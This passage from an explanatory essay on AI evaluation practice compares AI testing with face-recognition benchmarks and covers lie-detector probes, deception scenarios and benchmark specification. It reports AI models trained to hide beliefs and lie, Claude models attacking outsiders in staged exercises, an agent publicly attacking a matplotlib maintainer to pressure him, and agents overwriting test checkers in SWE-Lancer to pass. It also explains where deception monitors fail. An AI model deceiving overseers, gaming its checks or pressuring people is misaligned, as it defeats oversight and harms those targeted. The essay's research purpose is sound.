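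Cooney and colleagues then compared detectors on two kinds of lie. In the first, a model followed instructions to lie about facts it knew. In the second, the researchers had trained models to conceal something, such as a habit of inventing citations. One detector was a probe that reads a model's internal activity as it answers the question "did you lie?". Another looks for a pattern that suggests lying in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives each detector's ranking score, which doesn't use a threshold, and its balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed at a fixed threshold. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

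| Detector | Ranking score, instructed lies | Ranking score, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detector with the best ranking score on instructed lies had the worst score on trained lies. The two probes had the same ranking score on trained lies, 0.75, but at its threshold Goldowsky-Dill's probe was barely better than guessing, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52, while the other was clearly better. If its false alarm rate was still 1%, Goldowsky-Dill's probe caught only about 5% of the lies. A press release could quote only the 0.75, and its readers would not know about this difference.

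The ranking score shows that some information remains, so a different threshold would catch more of the trained lies. But an operator would need labelled examples of that model lying and telling the truth to choose the threshold, which nobody has for a model whose honesty is in doubt. Pangelinan and colleagues had the same difficulty with degraded face images.

A fourth detector uses another AI model to read the suspect model's written reasoning. It did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but that figure is inflated because Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the reasoning.

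The researchers made that selection because a false statement isn't a lie unless the speaker knows it is false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have learned only to repeat the statement, or may now treat the sky as green. To check for a hidden belief, they trained a model to assume that its user was female and to deny knowing the user's sex. When the user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model chose the feminine form of the verb. On tasks unlike those used in training, the better of their two base models acted on the belief in 78% of cases.

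Older test sets may contain many false labels. Cooney and colleagues checked a collection in which Llama 3.3 70B had supposedly lied under pressure, using an AI model that disagreed with 34% of the labels on the supposed lies. NIST has mislabelled photographs too, but it can in principle find out who is in a picture, while there is no comparable record of what a model believed.

### One bad case in 10,000

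Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive responses, gives false alarms on 1% of honest ones, and monitors a model that deceives once in 10,000 responses. Among a million responses, 100 are deceptive and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 alerts are real, or about one in 106. At the corrected detection rate of 73%, about one in 138 is real. Police cameras have the same base-rate problem on a street with few wanted people.

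For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 without lowering the detection rate. Current test sets are too small to show that a detector meets that standard. Cooney and colleagues used about 5,000 responses in their main test of instructed lies, and half of those responses were honest. A detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about ten times the required rate, would have about an 8% chance of raising no false alarms on the 2,500 honest responses.

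A scan can be useful even when few of its alerts are real cases, as long as each alert is easy to check. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Most of the flags weren't errors, because the first scan was meant to find any transcript in which Claude might have had internet access, not only those with misconduct. But no team of people could have read them all.

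Anthropic already knew about all four incidents, so finding them again is a weak check on how many the search missed. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. An earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident.

If the tested model never commits sabotage, every run flagged as sabotage is a false alarm. UK AISI used an AI model to score the runs in its sabotage tests, and this scorer flagged a few as spontaneous sabotage. Staff read those runs and attributed every flag to the scorer's mistakes. Without that check, AISI would have published a small but alarming rate of sabotage.

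Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. An auditor can treat an alert as a reason to look more closely, and even a moderately good detector helps with that. A developer might instead want to claim with 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support that claim.

### What a staged scenario can show

Most evidence that models might scheme against their developers comes from scenarios that researchers have written. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this evidence is easy to overinterpret. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve a goal, and they borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, an opossum plays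 dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. Only the bluff is strategic, but in a single episode, instinctive deception like the opossum's can look much like it.

A dog that whines at the door without needing to go out may be manipulating its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A tester can help distinguish the two by changing what the owner seems to believe and checking whether the dog changes its approach. Smith and colleagues recommend testing models in the same way, by making small changes to the scenario. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned to react to the name, so a detector that works on it may not work on a model that gives wrong answers as part of a plan.

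Chatbots have seldom deceived people by default, so researchers often test them in fictional scenarios that encourage deception. This makes it unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or playing a character as instructed. The scenario can also change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statements are sincere.

A staged test can show that a behaviour is possible without showing how often it occurs. Anthropic (2026) describes its scenarios as a record of what turns up when researchers "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment" under controlled conditions. One clear case refutes the claim that a model would never do such a thing. However, the rate of misconduct in these tests is not a forecast, because researchers choose scenarios that they expect to provoke misconduct. The rate therefore depends partly on their choice, as scores did in the FERET tests.

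Published rates of attacks on outsiders by Claude models include 60% for Mythos 5 in AISI's staged exercises, 21% for its runs in the original test, and about one in 120 million transcripts in Anthropic's search. The figures cover different models and slightly different acts, but they differ mainly because few of the 481 million transcripts Anthropic searched gave a model both a reason to attack and an internet connection. None of the three measures the risk to a company that lets an agent work online for a month. Estimating that risk would require the attack rate on tasks like the company's own.

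Events outside the laboratory have weakened the suspicion that such behaviour exists only in stories. Anthropic cites an AI agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used plotting library. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The case doesn't show how often agents do such things, or whether this one had anything that could be called a plan. Whether it had a plan matters to anyone building a detector or predicting what the model will do next, even if it hardly matters to the maintainer.

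Researchers can also test the role-playing explanation. If a model attacks only because it takes the scenario for fiction, evidence that the target is real should stop it. Such evidence didn't stop Mythos 5 in the replays of the July run, but those replays were simulations, so the result depends on how realistic the simulator was. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of that experiment because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust its results.

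## How to specify an evaluation so that a changed task is visible

Readers can tell that a task has changed only if the testers wrote down what it was. Published AI results seldom include enough detail for this. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and checked what accompanied each score. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks step by step with tools, every record lacked the plan and the limits of the test. Some of this information may exist elsewhere, because part of the collection came from leaderboards, which often list little besides scores.

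Without these details, two different tests can have the same name. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by up to 20 percentage points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found conflicting scores for the same Llama model on a well-known set of exam questions. After a long investigation, they found that the scores differed because they came from different harnesses.

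Even the rate of such conflicts depends on the denominator. Reuel and colleagues found that scores reported by different parties differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs that more than one party had reported, but in 51.9% of the 181 groups of results that came from several organisations.

### What reviewers of AI tests have found

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no collection of test questions can measure a general ability such as understanding language. One of their examples is GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. Doing well on GLUE shows only that a model can do the eight or nine remaining tasks, although the benchmark is named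 for general language understanding. Raji and colleagues contrast such benchmarks with FERET, which the Department of Defense funded because it wanted to use face recognition. They recommend reserving benchmarks for specific tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as audits and error analyses.

Their paper makes its case through examples, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

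The percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also left out tests that companies publish without peer review. Its eight recommendations include defining the ability first, choosing questions that represent it, and checking whether models fail for unrelated reasons. For example, exams designed to be taken without a calculator use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam is weak evidence of how well it handles larger numbers.

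Tests of agents have an additional problem, because a program has to decide whether the agent has succeeded. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, checked ten popular tests against two conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and the program should pass an agent only if the agent has completed the task. Seven tests violated the first condition and seven violated the second.

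In a test of airline customer service, 38% of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. On these tasks, the scoring program passed any agent that left the bookings unchanged, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, ahead of one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 35%. A face recognition system that never raises an alarm is likewise right about nearly everyone who walks past. In a programming test called SWE-Lancer, an agent could overwrite the files that checked its work and score 100% without solving anything. Scores can also be too low. In a test of computer use, changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points.

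A sound test can be hard to interpret if the developer doesn't report how it worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria include stating which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. STREAM covers only reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can meet the standard if readers could discover the flaws from it.

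*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three reports fully described the elicitation or stated what result would have refuted its conclusions. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. The test's developer later ran both models on the recommended version, which requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The question sets differed slightly, but the easier format had probably hidden o3's progress.

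Official guidance has begun to cover some of this. In January 2026, NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, for public comment and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it advises evaluators to qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. The Princeton researchers want it to require repeated runs too. In their tests of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which includes giving the same result on repeated attempts, hardly improved.

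Nine countries and the European Union have also issued joint guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to record each change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. It excludes uplift trials and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which provide much of the evidence on dangerous biology and alignment.

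### Does the advice improve practice?

Zhu and colleagues report the only before-and-after result in this literature. They applied their own checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. The scoring program had counted one kind of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed it, and this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. The researchers also closed a shortcut to a server that agents weren't supposed to reach, which lowered success rates by 10 points. The checklist can therefore uncover serious mistakes when the people who wrote it apply it, but it is unknown whether it works as well for other teams.

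Bean and colleagues didn't test the effect of their recommendations. Reed and colleagues examined three reports that came out before STREAM, so their results could serve as a baseline for newer reports. Even a clear improvement might have other causes, such as new disclosure laws. Uptake of one recommendation, registering a plan in advance, looks poor, since Reuel and colleagues' records for 635 benchmarks included no links to such plans.

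The case for writing specifications therefore rests mainly on the errors they would expose, and the face recognition record has plenty of those.

### Nine items

A claim about an evaluation should state the nine items in this table. Each would have exposed or prevented a problem in face recognition.

| Item | What happened in face recognition |
|---|---|
| Task | Researchers tested searches in which everyone was in the gallery, although real searches include strangers |
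| People or systems compared | Some accounts said DeepFace had beaten humans, although it scored below people who could see the faces |
| Conditions | The best system of 2002 verified 95% of people indoors and 54% outdoors |
| Elicitation | One system's identification rate rose from 26% to 84% after other software had turned the faces to the front |
| Scoring rule | A search that put the right man 20th did well by Bledsoe's measure and failed by the rank-1 measure |
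| Operating point | Amazon and the ACLU argued over results at thresholds of 80% and 99% |
| Denominator | Critics and police described London's false alerts as 81% and 0.1% |
| Uncertainty | A false alarm rate of 0.00018% in Berlin came from about four false alerts |
| Decision rule, fixed before the results | British police chiefs loosened a threshold after seeing how many leads the stricter one had cost |

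Three of the items are easy to confuse in tests of AI. The scoring rule determines what earns marks, the operating point is the minimum score at which an attempt counts as a success, and the decision rule determines what follows from the overall result. The decision rule must depend on the use. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's example that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying iris flowers, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want at least 99% accuracy in classifying it as edible or poisonous.

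The first eight items still help readers if testers supply them after the test. Testers have to set the decision rule before the test, because once they have seen the results, they can choose a rule that gives the answer they want.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer announces that its model "gives novices no meaningful help" with dangerous laboratory work, without specifying who counts as a novice, what they tried to do or how much help would be meaningful. The table restates the claim so that a trial could refute it. The definition of a novice follows an example in STREAM, and the rest is invented.

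| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Complete three harmless laboratory exercises that need the same skills as the dangerous work |
| People compared | 600 people with at most an undergraduate science degree; a random half have the model and the internet, the others have the internet without AI |
| Conditions | Eight weeks in a supervised laboratory, with the same equipment for everyone |
| Elicitation | One named version of the model with its safeguards off, a day's training for users, and instructions that researchers have refined on other exercises |
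| Scoring rule | Graders who don't know which group a person is in mark each exercise out of 100 |
| Operating point | A person succeeds by scoring at least 70 on all three |
| Denominator | Everyone assigned to each group, including people who drop out |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval for the difference between the two success rates |
| Decision rule | The claim holds only if the whole interval is below 10 percentage points; the developer registers this before the trial |

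In the trial, 66 of the 300 people with the model succeed (22%), compared with 60 of the 300 without it (20%). The difference is 2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 9, so the claim holds. The developer can now say that novices with this version of the model were at most 10 points more likely to complete the exercises within eight weeks than novices with only the internet. This is much narrower than "no meaningful help", but readers can check it.

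The next table changes one part of the trial at a time.

| Version of the trial | Successes with the model | Successes without it | Difference in points (95% interval) | Does the claim hold? | Item that exposes the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As specified | 66 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 2 (−5 to 9) | yes | |
| A written plan replaces the laboratory work | 150 of 300 | 90 of 300 | 20 (12 to 28) | no | task |
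| The trial ends after two weeks | 36 of 300 | 12 of 300 | 8 (4 to 12) | no | conditions |
| The pass mark is 50 | 150 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 10 (2 to 18) | no | operating point |
| The interval must be below 5 points | 66 of 300 | 60 of 300 | 2 (−5 to 9) | no | decision rule |

In this example, the model helps people plan, helps them finish sooner, and brings more of them up to a mediocre standard, but it makes little difference to how many do all three exercises well in eight weeks. A developer that wrote the specification after running the trial could pick the one version in which the claim holds and still publish only true numbers. A critic could do the same with any of the other versions.

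If the second group could use last year's AI models, the trial would measure only what the new model adds to them. The result can also change depending on who is counted in the denominator, as it did when Hong and colleagues left out people who had missed more than a few sessions.

The limit of 10 points is a judgement about how much additional risk is acceptable. The specification doesn't prove that this limit is right, but it lets people who disagree see what they are disagreeing with.

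### Releasing the result of every attempt

An outsider with each person's marks and completion dates from the invented trial could calculate four of the five rows without rerunning the trial, and could also try a pass mark of 60. FERET's testers similarly kept the full set of similarity scores and built many tests from one run.

The same approach works for a model's repeated attempts. Suppose two models each try ten tasks five times. Model X succeeds every time on six tasks and never on the other four, while Model Y succeeds in three of its five attempts at every task.

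| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all attempts | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five | 60% | 100% |
| Five successes in five | 60% | 0% |

Developers would usually publish the average, which makes the models look identical. An attacker who can keep trying would prefer Model Y, and a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised would prefer Model X, provided it could avoid the four tasks that X can't do. Either could work this out from a file that lists the outcome of every attempt.

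In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators should release results for each question by default, because without them nobody can assess whether a test measures what its name suggests. Such data also help evaluators estimate the uncertainty in reported accuracy. In AI 800-3, NIST analysed results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that a statistical model can often estimate this uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

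Transcripts of the attempts would reveal still more. Anyone reading the airline transcripts would soon have noticed that an agent was passing tasks with empty replies. If the file marks refusals separately from wrong answers, outsiders can score them either way. But if the testers gave the model poor instructions or no tools, rescoring won't show what it could have done with better instructions or with tools.

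### Where the comparison with faces breaks down

Questions about harm and intent often have no right answer, unlike questions about identity. Testers also can't let novices try to build a weapon to see how many succeed, so they have to use harmless exercises and argue that the results apply to real weapons. A specification makes that argument easier to examine, but it can't provide the missing evidence that the results apply.

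Testers who want to measure intent can specify a behaviour to count instead. Two people reading the same transcript can usually agree on whether "the model tried to deliver an attack on an outsider", but they may disagree on whether "the model was scheming". Specifying behaviour makes the count more reliable, though the count doesn't show why the model acted as it did or whether it would do so elsewhere.

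AI developers also keep changing their models, whereas an algorithm submitted to NIST stays the same. NIST could compare the software of 2013 and 2018 on the same secret photographs, but an AI developer may retrain a model, alter its standing instructions or add safeguards between the test and the release. STREAM therefore asks for the exact version tested, and readers shouldn't assume that a claim about one version holds for the next.

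Some of these changes are what a test is meant to produce, since a developer should fix the misconduct that testers find. But if the fixed model behaves well in the same scenario, the fix may work only in that scenario. New scenarios written to the same specification would be a better check.

Safety also limits what testers can publish. A full set of questions about biological weapons could help someone build one. STREAM allows developers to withhold such details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. Readers then have to trust that body, much as they had to trust METR after Anthropic cut evidence from its assessment.

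Secrecy is a weaker excuse for omitting the rest of the specification. If the worked example were a real trial, the exercises and the instructions to the model might be sensitive, but the number of people, the pass mark, the denominator and the decision rule would be of almost no use to an attacker.

### What strict specifications cost

Writing down the nine items takes little time. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Most of the effort goes into running a test precise enough to satisfy the decision rule.

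If the model in the worked example made no difference, a trial with 600 people would have about an 86% chance of confirming the claim. With 150 people, roughly the size of the trial by Hong and colleagues, the chance would be only about a third. Lowering the limit from 10 points to 5 would require about 2,400 people to keep the 86% chance. A small company might be unable to afford that, and a strict rule could then keep a harmless model off the market.

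Developers could reduce the expense by starting with a cheap test that a dangerous model should pass easily. In one of STREAM's examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills. Only models that score 60% or higher would need further testing. This saves money as long as some models fail the cheap test, but fewer and fewer models do.

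Trials also take time, and models improve in the meantime. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November 2026, they more than triple in the six months a team might need to plan, run and write up a trial. Those horizons come mostly from software tasks, so progress in biology may be slower, but even a careful trial could be published when few people still use the model it tested. Testers can reduce the problem by running an unchanged older test alongside each new one, so that they can tell whether higher scores come from better models or easier questions.

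A detailed specification is also narrow. The worked example covers one kind of novice and three exercises, so a hospital or a bank would need a different specification. NIST has drafted a framework for organisations that want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes this framework as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". However, results from tailored tests are harder to compare with each other.

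The most serious objection is that publishing the details of an evaluation encourages developers to tailor their models to it. Raji and colleagues recount that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, to make its products look better. In tests for dangerous capabilities, developers have the opposite incentive, to make their models look less capable. The nearest precedent may be Volkswagen, mentioned by McCaslin and colleagues, which manipulated emissions tests to make its diesel cars look cleaner. A developer that knew the three exercises could train its model to be unhelpful with only those.

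Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams try to improve on one benchmark, they gradually select methods that suit it, even if no one cheats, as with Labeled Faces in the Wild.

One reply is to publish the specification and keep the questions secret, which combines two of the four precepts from the face recognition tests of 2002. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has begun testing AI models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text. Secret questions stop developers from training on the answers, but they also stop outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. Because the airline test was public, Zhu and colleagues could discover that an agent passed by doing nothing. Test designers can get some of both benefits by publishing the scoring program and a sample of the questions, then releasing the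 remaining questions when they replace them.

It helps to have evaluators who gain nothing from a low score, because secrecy doesn't make anyone try harder to get the best out of a model. In the data Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders were somewhat more open but still disclosed only 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers disclosed none. To test for dangerous capabilities, outside evaluators also need a version of the model without safeguards and enough time to learn how to use it, and usually only the developer can give them either.
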